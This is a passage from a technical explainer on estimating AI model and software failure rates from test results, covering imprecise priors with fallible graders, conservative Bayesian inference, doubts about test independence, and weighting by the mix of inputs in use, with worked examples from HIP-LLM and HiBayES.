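If the grader makes mistakes independently, with d and e known and the same for every input, the probability of a particular record with k flags in n tests is r^k × (1 − r)^(n − k).

Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, applied Walley's model to this situation. If the grader can make both kinds of mistake, however rarely, the range for the probability that the next input really fails stays at 0 to 1 after any number of tests. The same happens if the error rate varies from test to test, or if the assessor is uncertain about it and describes it with a continuous distribution.

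This happens because a fallible grader's verdicts can't contradict an extreme prior. Suppose an assessor is almost certain that the model always fails, and the grader passes an output. If the grader were perfect, the assessor would have to admit that the model sometimes succeeds, but because it is fallible, the assessor can conclude that it missed another failure. Walley's set contains such priors, arbitrarily close to certainty.

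Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, extended the result to every near-ignorance set of priors. Their condition is that the observed record has a positive probability for every value of p, and that this probability changes continuously with p. The proof for the upper end goes roughly as follows:

1. The set is vacuous about the next input, so it contains a sequence of priors whose average value of p approaches 1. Since p can't exceed 1, these priors must put nearly all their weight close to p = 1.
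2. The record has some positive probability c when p = 1, and by continuity at least c/2 when p is close enough to 1. For all other values of p, its probability is at most 1.
3. The record can therefore favour the other values of p over those near 1 by a factor of at most 2/c. This factor may be enormous, but it is fixed once the tests are over.
4. Further along the sequence, the priors put less and less weight on those other values. Eventually this weight is too small for a factor of 2/c to matter, so the average of p after testing also approaches 1.

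The same argument applies to the lower end, with p = 0. The argument fails at the second step if the grader is perfect, because even one pass then has probability zero when p = 1.

Piatti and colleagues also show which grading mistakes keep each end of the range from moving in Walley's model. The upper probability of failure falls below 1 only if the grader passes at least one output and never misses a failure. The lower probability rises above 0 only if the grader flags at least one output and never raises a false alarm. A tester can therefore still lower the upper probability with a grader that raises false alarms, as long as it never misses a failure.

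### Excluding the most extreme priors

Piatti and colleagues considered three ways around the problem, all of which start by predicting the grader's verdicts instead of the failures. The first restricts the flag rate r to the range from e to d. If we start near-ignorant about r, it could still be anywhere in that range, however many verdicts we collect.

The second applies Walley's model to the flags as if r could be anything from 0 to 1, and then converts the result into a failure probability. This can give an impossible value. In an example from the 2005 paper, a grader that is wrong 20% of the time in each direction flags none of ten outputs. With s = 2, even the upper probability of failure is about −6%.

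The third approach treats the verdicts as correct. Most people who use the model do this, and Piatti and colleagues acknowledge that it has given useful results in practice, though the theory doesn't justify it. They call this conflict between theory and practice an open problem.

They suggest fixing this by excluding priors that are too close to certainty. In preliminary experiments, this was enough for learning to resume. The assessor is then no longer nearly ignorant in the original sense, and the cutoff needs a justification, which they don't provide.

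The cutoff may not have to be chosen precisely, though. Suppose a grader catches 90% of failures and never raises a false alarm, and it passes 1,000 outputs in a row. With s = 1 and every prior included, the next input's chance of failing ranges from 0 to 1. But if the model always failed, the probability of 1,000 passes would be 10^−1,000. If the assessor excludes only priors that start with a failure probability above 1 − 10^−100, the upper probability drops to about 0.11%. A cutoff of 99% gives almost the same figure.

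An example in the 2005 paper shows the same thing with much weaker evidence. The grader is wrong 20% of the time, and 12 of 35 results are of the kind in question. The probability that the next result is really of that kind climbs to 1 as t increases, but the climb is visible only when the part of the graph with t above 0.99999 is magnified. On the full graph, the probability seems never to rise above about 0.34.

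I think this is a stronger objection to claiming complete ignorance about the next input than to using a range. Hardly anyone would defend a prior that 1,000 passes from a decent grader couldn't change. But the result shows that an assessor can't justify a range by claiming to assume nothing, since getting a useful range requires excluding such priors.

### Correcting for known error rates

With a single ordinary prior, small grading errors have small effects. If the grader above passes 1,000 outputs, the average failure rate under a uniform prior is 0.11%, compared with 0.10% for a perfect grader. A tester who only wants a point estimate can solve the formula for r:

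p = (r − e) / (d − e).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. Suppose a model that serves as the grader flags 3% of outputs, catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of acceptable outputs. The corrected failure rate is 0.02/0.89, or 2.2%. (If the grader flags fewer outputs than its false-alarm rate alone would produce, the formula gives a negative number, and the tester should report zero with an upper bound.)

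When failures are rare, most flags are false alarms. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, this grader will flag about 11 outputs in 1,000, and only one will be a real failure. The corrected estimate then depends heavily on the exact false-alarm rate. Suppose the tester estimated the 1% rate from 1,000 outputs that people had judged acceptable, ten of which the grader flagged. The two-sided 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is 0.48% to 1.83%. In the example with 3% of outputs flagged, that uncertainty alone means the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from 1.3% to 2.8%.

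Testers can remove false alarms by checking every flagged output, but this won't reveal the failures the grader missed. To measure the grader's detection rate, they need outputs already known to be failures. If the grader catches 45 out of 50, the 95% interval for its detection rate is about 78% to 97%. After 1,000 passes, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.30% if the grader catches every failure, 0.33% if it catches 90% of them, and 0.38% if it catches 78%. But those 50 known failures will often come from deliberate fault-hunting, and the grader may catch them more easily than failures in ordinary use.

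## What can be guaranteed when only part of a prior belief can be justified?

Many assessors can claim more than a near-ignorant assessor, who claims almost nothing about the next input, but cannot justify a single prior, which requires a claim about every possible failure rate. For example, they may be able to defend the claim that there is a 50% chance that a system has no faults, but have no idea how often it fails if it does have some. *Conservative Bayesian inference* considers every prior that agrees with the claims they can defend, updates each one on the test results and reports the least favourable answer.

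Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced the method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* to check reasoning they had met in safety assessments. For example, an engineer is 99% confident that a component fails on fewer than one input in 100,000, and therefore feels safe treating one in 1,000 as a certain upper bound. But the worst prior that fits this belief puts 99% of its weight on a failure rate of one in 100,000 and the other 1% on a component that always fails. The component then fails on the next input with probability 1.001%, about ten times the engineer's supposedly cautious figure. In general, an assessor with doubt x that the failure rate is below y can guarantee only that the probability of failure on the next input is at most x + y − xy. The engineer can guarantee one in 1,000 only if their doubt is below 0.1%.

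The issue came up in the early 1990s with the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported a failure probability of one in 10,000 for its main protection software. The regulators accepted one in 1,000 instead, after a review of the rest of the plant showed that this would be enough. Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody stated how confident the assessors were in either figure.

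### One belief and a clean run

Suppose the assessor's only belief is that the failure rate p is exactly zero with probability θ. The system then passes n tests, and the assessor wants the chance that it will also pass the next m inputs. Let A(k) be the average of (1 − p)^k over whatever distribution p has if it isn't zero. By Bayes' rule, the chance is

(θ + (1 − θ) × A(n + m)) / (θ + (1 − θ) × A(n)).

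Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, found the lowest value this can take, in two steps.

1. Replace the unknown distribution with a single failure rate q, chosen so that (1 − q)^n equals A(n). The denominator stays the same. The numerator can only fall, because A(n + m) is at least (1 − q)^(n + m) for any distribution. So the worst prior puts all of the remaining weight on one point.
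2. Find the worst q. If q is high, the tests would almost certainly have exposed it. If q is very low, it will do little harm in the next m inputs. The worst value is in between.

When θ = 1/2 and m = n, the chance becomes (1 + z²)/(1 + z), where z = (1 − q)^n. This equals 1 at z = 0 and z = 1, and its minimum is 2√2 − 2, or about 0.83, at z = √2 − 1. So whatever n is, the assessor can guarantee a chance of at least about 83% that the system handles another n inputs without failing. With n = 1,000, the failure rate that gives this minimum is about one in 1,135.

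For other values of θ, the same calculation gives 2√θ/(1 + √θ) when m = n. Here are the guarantees after 1,000 passes:

| Prior probability of no faults | Chance that the next 1,000 all pass | Chance that the next million all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | at least 18.2% | at least 1.0% |
| 10% | at least 48.1% | at least 10.1% |
| 50% | at least 82.8% | at least 50.2% |
| 90% | at least 97.4% | at least 90.1% |

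Without any belief that the system might be fault-free, θ is zero and the method guarantees nothing. Walley's model with s = 1, which restricts the priors differently, gives a probability of at least 50% that the next 1,000 inputs cause no failures, but the lower bound falls to 0.1% for the next million. The belief that the system might be fault-free matters most over long periods, because a fault-free system never fails.

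Strigini and Povyakalo apply this to a car fleet that has run for a year without a safety failure. The chance of another failure-free year is above 80% if the assessor was initially 50% confident that the system had no faults, and above 95% if the assessor was 90% confident. They also note that a program with no faults has a failure rate of zero under any distribution of use, as long as the possible inputs and the requirements stay the same.

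### A prior that only looks pessimistic

Filling in the missing part of the prior with a uniform distribution, as Haldane did, can understate the risk of failure. The uniform distribution seems pessimistic because it means that a faulty system fails on half of its inputs on average, but a clean run quickly shifts belief from such a system to p = 0. After 1,000 passes, Haldane's prior, which starts with a 50% belief that p = 0, gives a 0.05% chance of any failure in the next 1,000 inputs. The worst case for the same 50% belief is 17.2%, more than 300 times as high.

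The worst prior also depends on the question. In the example with θ = 1/2, the prior that minimises the chance of another clean run gives a 71% chance, after the tests, that the system has no faults. An assessor can't report that 71% as a guarantee, because other priors that fit the same belief give a lower figure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) makes the general point that this kind of conservatism depends on the evidence, the stated beliefs, the statistical model and the claim.

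One failure removes the guarantee because it rules out p = 0, and the assessor has said nothing about the other possible rates. The worst case is then a system that nearly always fails. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this fragility as an advantage, because when a product that people thought was free of design faults fails, engineers normally take it out of service, find the cause and start again with a repaired product and a new prior.

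### How far can tests raise the probability of perfection?

The assessor may want to know the chance that the system is *perfect*, meaning that it will never fail in its intended use. This can help bound the chance that redundant systems fail together. Suppose channel A fails on one input in 1,000, and a much simpler channel B has a 10% chance of being imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby showed that the chance of both failing on a random input is then at most 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. They assumed only that, once the two probabilities are known, whether A fails on a given input is independent of whether B is perfect, not that the two channels fail independently.

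Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, asked how much a clean run raises the probability of perfection. Their assessor states two beliefs: that the system is perfect with probability θ, and that its failure rate is above some value y with probability x. The worst prior puts the weight between these two possibilities on failure rates just above zero, which tests can't distinguish from perfection. After n passes, the guaranteed probability of perfection is

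θ / (1 − x + x × (1 − y)^n).

Even an endless run without failures raises this only to θ/(1 − x), which is 50.5% when θ = 50% and x = 1%.

Zhao and colleagues found this disappointing and looked for priors that no reasonable assessor would hold. They argued that it makes sense to give a failure rate of exactly zero its own probability, but rarely any other exact rate. So they spread the rest of the weight smoothly, using Beta distributions as an illustration. This alone hardly helped, because a Beta distribution with less than one imagined failure still concentrates weight near zero, so they also required at least one imagined failure and one imagined pass.

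| Passes | Guarantee with every prior allowed | Lowest value found after excluding these priors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.3% | 55.7% |
| 10,000 | 50.5% | 78.1% |
| 100,000 | 50.5% | 96.4% |

The second column is less secure than the first. Zhao and colleagues found its values numerically and had not proved that they were the lowest, and they accept that a regulator could reasonably refuse the Beta assumption. The tests are the same in both columns, so the difference between 50.5% and 96.4% comes entirely from deciding which priors are unreasonable. An assessor has to make that decision before seeing the results, because making it afterwards would amount to changing a belief because its consequences were inconvenient.

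### Can the method work for a neural network?

The beliefs in these examples suit a small, simple program that engineers have analysed closely. Few people would give a large neural network much chance of never failing. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, say that nobody can expect driverless-car software, which relies on imperfect machine learning to perform a complex task, never to fail. If θ is close to zero, the guarantee is also close to zero.

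The usual reply is to put the weight θ on failure rates at or below a small stated value ε, instead of on zero. Strigini and Povyakalo outlined this idea under the name "quasi-fault-freeness", and Salako and Muhammad solved the general case, in which the assessor can give probabilities for any number of ranges of p and the tests can include failures. With one stated value and no failures, the worst prior puts θ on exactly ε, which multiplies the earlier guarantee for the next m inputs by (1 − ε)^m.

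Suppose an assessor gives a 50% chance that a model's failure rate is at most one in a million, and the model passes 1,000 tests. The chance that it passes the next 1,000 is then at least 82.8%. If the assessor's limit is one in 10,000 instead, the chance is at least 75%, and if it is one in 1,000, at least 30%. So for short periods, the assessor doesn't need to believe that the model could be perfect. For the next million inputs, that belief matters much more. The guarantee is 50.2% if the assessor gives a 50% chance that the model never fails, but it falls to 18.5% if the limit is one in a million and to nearly zero if it is one in 10,000.

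The reply solves the mathematical problem, but the assessor still needs evidence for the 50%. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest using the record of similar products from the same development process, but warn that the new product may always be an exception. A developer with long records of earlier models could perhaps defend a modest failure rate this way. But a low failure rate, unlike freedom from faults, may not hold when the users change.

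### Doubting that the tests are independent

All of these guarantees assume that, given p, each test passes or fails independently of the others. This assumption can be wrong, since a driverless car may make several mistakes in a row in sudden bad weather, and a program may keep failing once its memory is corrupted. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let assessors state how much they doubt independence. The paper uses Klotz's model, in which each result can depend on the one before it. Besides the failure rate p, the model has a parameter λ, the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. The results are independent if λ equals p, while a higher λ makes both failures and passes cluster.

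In the extreme case, λ = 1, the first result repeats forever. A system with p = 0.0001 then passes any number of tests with probability 99.99%, so a run without failures gives almost no information about p. This could happen if every test were easier than typical inputs, or if the grader missed the failures.

Suppose an assessor is 75% confident that p is at most one in 100,000 and wants to know whether it is at most one in 10,000. The 75% and the two rates come from an example in Salako and Zhao's 2023 paper. The table shows the guaranteed confidence when the assessor is sure that the tests are independent, and when there is a 5% chance that their results cluster.

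| Passes, no failures | Sure of independence | 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 84.6% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 89.9% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 84.7% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 9.2% |

With some doubt about independence, confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero as the system keeps passing tests. A system that fails once in 100,000 independent inputs has only a 0.7% chance of passing 500,000 tests, but under the clustered explanation such a run is almost certain, so the run is evidence for clustering. Salako and Zhao proved that the same decline eventually happens with a complete, continuous prior for p if the assessor gives any probability at all to clustering. Doubt in the other direction, that a failure makes the next failure less likely, had no visible effect on their results after a run without failures.

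Believing that the system may be perfect prevents the decline, because a perfect system would also pass every test. If the assessor gives perfection a 70% chance and clustering 5%, confidence climbs to about 93% and stays there, because further passes can't distinguish a perfect system from one whose tests never reveal a failure.

When a system can't be perfect, a small doubt about whether its tests are independent can have a large effect on the failure rate an assessor can rule out. Salako and Zhao calculated the failure rate that an assessor could be 99% confident the system would not exceed after 100,000 passed tests, given an engineering goal of one failure in 100,000. This bound was 0.0047% when the assessor was certain that the tests were independent, but about 10% when the assessor had a 0.35% doubt.

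### Why a few failures can help

A record with some failures can give more confidence than a perfect one. If λ were 1, a system that failed once would keep failing, so a failure followed by a pass rules out λ = 1, the most pessimistic explanation for a long run of passes. In the last row of the table, the worst prior gives 9.2% confidence after 500,000 passes, but it would give almost 100% if one isolated test had failed.

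The guarantee improves by less than this because the worst prior changes with the evidence. A pessimist can now suppose that λ is slightly below 1, so that failures come in long clusters that eventually end. The pessimist can also suppose that a good system's failure rate is so close to zero that even one failure would be very surprising. To limit this, Salako and Zhao set a lower bound on the failure rate. In their driving example, the chance of a fatal accident per mile is assumed to be at least 10^−15, and the target is at most 10^−8, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States. If there is some doubt about independence, confidence that the car meets the target eventually falls as accident-free miles accumulate, but it can keep growing if there have been a few accidents.

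This requires a fairly strong starting position. If the assessor's belief in clustering is at least as strong as their belief that the car meets its engineering goal, isolated failures reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. Each extra failure also greatly increases the number of miles needed.

### When the record leaves out the kind of failure

Operating logs often record that a system failed but not how. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies how this missing detail affects a guarantee. The example is a driverless car's safety monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. The study is mathematical and uses illustrative targets and a made-up log.

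The assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor's total error rate is at most 1.09 × 10^−10 and wants to reach 95% confidence in a weaker limit. Because the monitor is a classifier, the assessor also assumes that it isn't perfect. Salako and Muhammad support this assumption by citing a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets that found persistent errors. They prove four theorems, covering assessors who do or don't know which kind of failure occurred. Some of these assessors set a minimum only for the total error rate, and others set one for each kind of error.

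Before any failure occurs, the missing detail makes no difference, so all four assessors need the same number of correct decisions. For example, they need about 76 million for a limit of one error in 100 million.

In the second scenario, the monitor makes one error just after the assessor has reached 95% confidence. Here is how many more correct decisions it takes to restore that confidence if the error came after about 900 billion correct ones:

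| What the assessor knows and assumes | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|
| Kind of failure unknown, either minimum | About 10 billion |
| Kind known, with a minimum rate of 10^−15 for each kind | About 10 trillion |
| Kind known, with a minimum for the total rate only | No number is enough |

Suppose the error was a false alarm. With a minimum only for the total, the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor's rare errors are all misses. In that case, one false alarm would prove that the monitor isn't good. If the log records only "failure", the same error could have been a miss, so the monitor could still be good. The assessor with less information therefore ends up more confident, even though both used a method designed to be cautious.

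The last row depends on the belief that a good monitor can never raise a false alarm, which few engineers would hold. Setting a minimum for each kind of error excludes that belief, but the gap is still a factor of about a thousand. Salako and Muhammad conclude that the method's guarantee covers only the evidence and model the assessor supplies. If the log doesn't show which kinds of failure occurred, they recommend calculating the guarantee for every possible combination and using the lowest. For two failures, the combinations are two false alarms, two misses, or one of each.

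## How is the rate estimated when the mix of inputs in use is uncertain?

Conservative Bayesian inference, like most of the methods before it, treats a model's inputs as a single stream with one failure rate. That works when the tests are a random sample of real use, but most test sets aren't. If half of a test set is coding and users seldom ask for code, the tester has good reason to expect a different result from the next user's request than from the next test. If the tester still thinks one coding task is much like another, it helps to divide the inputs into kinds, estimate a failure rate for each kind, and average the rates, weighted by how often users send each kind.

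### Alike only within a kind

This method relies on partial exchangeability, which de Finetti introduced in 1938, according to *The role of exchangeability in causal inference* (2020). The assessor sorts the trials into types and, as Fortini and Petrone explain, judges them exchangeable only within a type.

De Finetti's theorem carries over. With K kinds of input, the assessor reasons as if each kind k had its own unknown failure rate p_k, with one joint prior μ over all K rates. If the tests of kind k produce f_k failures in n_k tests, the probability of a particular record is

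∫ Π p_k^(f_k) × (1 − p_k)^(n_k − f_k) dμ(p_1, …, p_K), multiplied over all kinds k.

μ determines how much we can learn about one kind of input from tests of another. If the rates are independent under μ, we learn nothing about translation from a thousand coding tests. If μ assigns probability 1 to all the rates being equal, the kinds make no difference and all the inputs are exchangeable again. Most realistic cases are in between.

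Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, apply this to safety-relevant components such as a driverless car's object detector. They divide driving conditions into situations and treat outcomes as exchangeable only within each. In their running example, rain or no rain, low or high wind, and day or night make eight situations. Tested on an object detector for road images, the method revealed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single pooled failure rate had hidden. Because the car may not be sure which situation it is in, they split each observation among the situations according to how probable each one is. If there is a 70% chance that it was raining, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.7 of a failure in rain and 0.3 of a failure in dry weather.

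The number of situations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no features would make 1,024 of them, and many would have few tests or none.

### From the test mix to the use mix

Suppose a tester has run 1,000 tests of three kinds, and knows how often users send each kind.

| Kind of task | Tests | Failures | Failure rate | Share of tests | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 200 | 2 | 1% | 20% | 70% |
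| Translations | 300 | 9 | 3% | 30% | 25% |
| Code | 500 | 100 | 20% | 50% | 5% |

The model failed 111 tests, or 11.1%. To estimate the failure rate in use, the tester weights each kind's rate p_k by its share of use w_k:

p = Σ w_k × p_k = 0.70 × 1% + 0.25 × 3% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.45%.

This applies the first section's importance sampling to kinds of input instead of single inputs. Each summary test gets a weight of 3.5 (70% divided by 20%), and each coding test gets a weight of 0.1.

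Reweighting makes this estimate less precise. The standard error of the 2.45% is 0.56 percentage points, and more than three-quarters of the variance comes from the 200 summary tests. If the 1,000 tests had followed the use mix, the standard error would have been 0.47 points. The smallest possible standard error, about 0.42 points, comes from running each kind in proportion to w_k × √(p_k(1 − p_k)), which is about 530 summaries, 320 translations and 150 coding tasks. So some extra testing of failure-prone kinds improves the estimate, which fits Zhao's remark that one carefully sampled campaign can serve both debugging and acceptance.

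The calculation assumes that each kind of input fails as often in use as it did in the tests. If users' coding tasks are easier than the test set's and fail only 5% of the time, the overall rate is 1.7%. If users' documents are longer than the test documents and 3% of real summaries fail, the overall rate is 3.85%. A two-point error about summaries changes the overall rate more than a fifteen-point error about code. Treating long and short documents as separate kinds would make the assumption easier to believe but leave fewer tests of each kind.

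The same problem exists within a single task when nobody knows how often users choose each phrasing. Zhao suggests taking the lowest pass rate over a set of plausible frequencies instead of assuming one.

As with single inputs, reweighting also needs some tests of every kind.

### Weights from a usage log

The shares of use usually come from a log of past requests, and a log is a sample too. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, propose applying Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, which an earlier section derived for test results, to the log. If m_k of M logged requests are of kind k, its share of use runs from

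m_k / (M + s) to (m_k + s) / (M + s).

Suppose a log of 100 requests contains 70 summaries, 25 translations and 5 coding tasks. With s = 1, the share of coding tasks ranges from 4.95% to 5.94%. The three shares can't all be at their upper limits, because there is only one imagined request. The overall failure rate ranges from 2.44%, if that request is a summary, to 2.62%, if it is a coding task.

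This range, like the earlier ones from Walley's model, isn't a margin of error. Five coding tasks in 100 requests give a two-sided 95% interval of 1.6% to 11.3% for the true share of coding tasks. If summaries and translations keep their relative proportions, the overall failure rate could then be from 1.8% to 3.6%.

Uncertainty about the mix matters less when the kinds of input have similar failure rates. If all three kinds failed 3% of the time, the overall rate would be 3% whatever their mix.

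Logs have other gaps. Zhao notes that important groups of tasks may be sparse, that privacy limits what a developer can record about individual users, and that users' feedback is selective. He suggests judging an estimated mix by whether it helps predict failures in later use. (The log also describes past traffic, which may change, as a later section covers.)

### Kinds that the log has never seen

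Some future requests will be of kinds that don't appear in the log at all. Their share can still be estimated from the log. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method that, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts, came out of his work with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the share of future requests whose kind is new is

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of requests in the log).

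If 100 kinds appear once each in a log of 10,000 requests, about 1% of future requests will be of kinds the log doesn't contain.

To see why this works, take a kind whose share of use is u. The probability that it appears exactly once in n requests is n × u × (1 − u)^(n − 1), so it adds u × (1 − u)^(n − 1) to the average value of the estimate. The probability that it is missing from the log and appears in the next request is u × (1 − u)^n. These two amounts are almost the same for a rare kind. Summed over all kinds, the first gives the average value of the estimate, and the second gives the probability that the next request is of a kind missing from the log. On average, the estimate is too high by at most 1/n.

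*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the estimate to study facts that appear only once in training data, quotes a guarantee that holds for any distribution of kinds. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is at most

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n).

For 10,000 requests and 95% confidence, that margin is 5.1 percentage points, so an estimate of 1% guarantees only that the unseen share is below about 6%. With a million requests, the margin would be 0.5 points. The typical error for 10,000 requests is much smaller, because the count of 100 single appearances would vary by about ten from one such log to another, or 0.1 percentage points.

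Unlike the estimate from Walley's model, this one depends on how many kinds of failure have appeared only once. In the earlier example of six failures of six different kinds, it gives a 100% chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. If all six were of the same kind, it would give 0%. Six failures are too few to trust either figure much, but it makes sense for the chance to be higher when the failures are more varied.

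The answer also depends on how finely the tester sorts requests. If every distinct wording is its own kind, almost every kind appears once and nearly all future requests count as new, whereas with only three broad kinds the unseen share is probably zero. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) measures a related quantity, the share of use that falls in kinds with fewer than five examples. The paper first sorts motion-sensor recordings into 14 activities, then into 78 kinds that also reflect the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. When the recordings were divided even more finely, about 95% of use fell in kinds with fewer than five examples. The figure was the same for 275 hospital admissions sorted by the first four characters of the diagnosis code. The calculation uses each kind's observed frequency as its share, so it leaves out kinds with no examples, which are the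 ones Good–Turing was designed for.

No way of dividing the inputs into kinds avoids the problem. Broader kinds make the unseen share smaller, but they also make it harder to believe that all the inputs in a kind are alike.

### What a small untested share does to the bound

Let ε be the share of use that the tests can't reach, and p the failure rate on everything else. The untested inputs may all pass or all fail, so the overall failure rate is between

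(1 − ε) × p and (1 − ε) × p + ε.

Pal and colleagues split a model's accuracy into the same two parts, one for well-supported inputs and one for the rest.

Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests that represent 99% of real use. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate for that part is 0.030%. If the model could fail on every input in the untested 1%, the upper bound for all use rises to 1.03%. About 290 passes on inputs drawn at random from all real use would give the same bound. More tests on the same 99% cannot bring the bound below 1%. Based on these upper bounds, the chance of no failures in the next 1,000 requests is at least 74% if the tests represent all use, but could be as low as 0.003% if they miss 1% of it.

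Thirty tests from the missing 1% would do far more. If they all pass, the 95% upper bound for that part is 9.5%, and the upper bound for the whole drops to about 0.125%. (The chance that both bounds hold is only about 90%, so a tester who wants 95% overall needs slightly more tests.)

Unseen kinds of input cause this problem when the tests come from a source that can't produce some of the inputs users send, such as a benchmark or a tester's own list. If the tests are a random sample of use, the ordinary bound covers every kind of input, including the unseen ones.

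### Borrowing evidence from related kinds

The range above assumes nothing about untested inputs, but an assessor often has some evidence about them. For example, a model's failure rate on Python tasks is some evidence about its failure rate on C++ tasks, even if the two kinds of task can't be treated as exchangeable. *Partial pooling* uses this evidence by treating the failure rates of related kinds of input as draws from a common distribution, which is estimated from all of them together.

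Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues combine pooling with a set of priors and a use mix in HIP-LLM, which they released in November 2025. It works like this:

1. The assessor divides the tasks into broad domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divides each domain into subdomains.
2. Within a domain, every subdomain gets the same Beta prior for its pass rate. The prior has an average μ and a strength ν, so it acts like μν imagined passes and (1 − μ)ν imagined failures.
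3. Nobody knows μ and ν, so they have priors too. μ has a Beta prior with settings a and b, and ν has a Gamma prior (a distribution over positive numbers) whose average is c/d.
4. The assessor gives a, b, c and d ranges instead of single values, which makes a box of possible priors.
5. For each point tried in the box, Bayes' rule combines the prior with the test results. A weighted sum over subdomains, and then over domains, gives the overall pass rate.
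6. The lowest and highest results form the envelope.

The second step, pooling, mainly affects subdomains with little evidence of their own. Suppose μ is 90% and ν is 20, which is equivalent to adding 18 imagined passes and two imagined failures to each subdomain. If a subdomain has five failures in ten tests, its estimated failure rate falls from 50% to 23%. If it has 500 failures in 1,000 tests, the estimate falls only to 49%. The model also learns the strength ν from the data, so if the subdomains have very different pass rates, ν is low and the model pools less.

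HIP-LLM treats domains as independent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue that coding and law draw on separate skills, so failures in one reveal little about the other. An assessor who disagrees can place both in one larger domain.

In the experiments, a and b each range from 1 to 12, and c and d from 1 to 25. Before any testing, the probability that the next task passes therefore ranges from 1/13 to 12/13, or about 8% to 92%. This range is wide, but it isn't near-ignorance in Walley's sense. The program tries only 160 points in each domain's box, so it can miss the true extremes.

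Turning an expert's opinion into a box takes care, because the box can include priors that don't match the opinion. In one of the paper's examples, an assessor expects a pass rate between 80% and 90%, and the suggested ranges are 8 to 18 for a and 2 to 4 for b. Two corners of that box have averages of 80% (a = 8, b = 2) and 90% (a = 18, b = 2). But the corner at a = 8 and b = 4 has an average of 67%, which is much more pessimistic than the assessor's stated belief.

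### What HIP-LLM found

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on two coding test sets and two sets of reading questions. They had no record of real use, so they weighted the sets roughly by size. The last row below is the weighted sum of the scores they report.

| Test set | Share of assumed use | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
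| MBPP (basic Python) | 3% | 44.0% | 47.1% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| DS-1000 (data science) | 12% | 49.0% | 42.0% | 49.3% | 48.3% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 41% | 89.0% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| RACE-H (school reading tests) | 44% | 82.0% | 55.2% | 84.0% | 85.9% |
| Weighted pass rate | 100% | 79.8% | 68.1% | 81.2% | 81.2% |

GPT-4o's failure rate depends heavily on the mix of reading tasks, as the first section showed, but Sonnet 4.5's depends on it much less. When RACE-H goes from 10% to 90% of those tasks, the pass rate implied by Sonnet 4.5's scores falls only from 89% to 85%. The envelopes showed the same pattern. A developer who doesn't know the mix can therefore estimate Sonnet 4.5's failure rate much more precisely than GPT-4o's.

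The paper's overall results are harder to use because they don't match its scores. Its curves for future tasks start at pass rates between about 80% and 87% and rank GPT-4o second, but GPT-4o's scores average 68% under the stated weights. The discussion of RACE-H also ranks Haiku 3.5 last, although it has the highest score on that dataset.

HIP-LLM also estimates the chance of no failures in the next n tasks, by averaging the nth power of the pass rate over the posterior. That chance dropped quickly for every model. The envelopes widened up to about six tasks and then narrowed. To see why, suppose the pass rate is either 81% or 82%. The chance of five passes in a row is then 35% or 37%, so the gap grows from one point to about two. For twenty in a row, the chance is 1.5% or 1.9%, and the gap is small because both are close to zero. A narrow envelope at twenty tasks therefore reflects near-certainty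 that the model will fail at least once.

### One prior instead of a box

HIP-LLM takes its structure and test sets from *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), an earlier framework from the UK AI Security Institute that uses a single prior. *HiBayES* fitted a statistical model with partial pooling to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results and estimated a pass rate of 47% on 1,257 coding questions (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions (83% to 85%).

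The overall estimate was roughly two-thirds, midway between the estimates for the two domains. Luettgau and colleagues preferred this to averaging over all the questions, which would give about 78% because the reasoning sets are larger. The first figure weights the domains equally and the second weights them by their number of benchmark questions, so neither is a failure rate in use. HIP-LLM's main advantage over HiBayES is that it explicitly includes the mix of inputs in use, although its experiments based that mix on the sizes of the test sets.

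Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call the HiBayES prior non-informative, while Luettgau and colleagues call it mildly informative and argue that treating every performance level as equally likely is often unreasonable. The second description is more accurate. In the example above, the overall log-odds of passing has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which gives the overall pass rate a 95% chance of being between 12% and 88%. A pass rate of 99.9% is almost seven standard deviations from the mean, so someone estimating rare failures would need to choose another prior.

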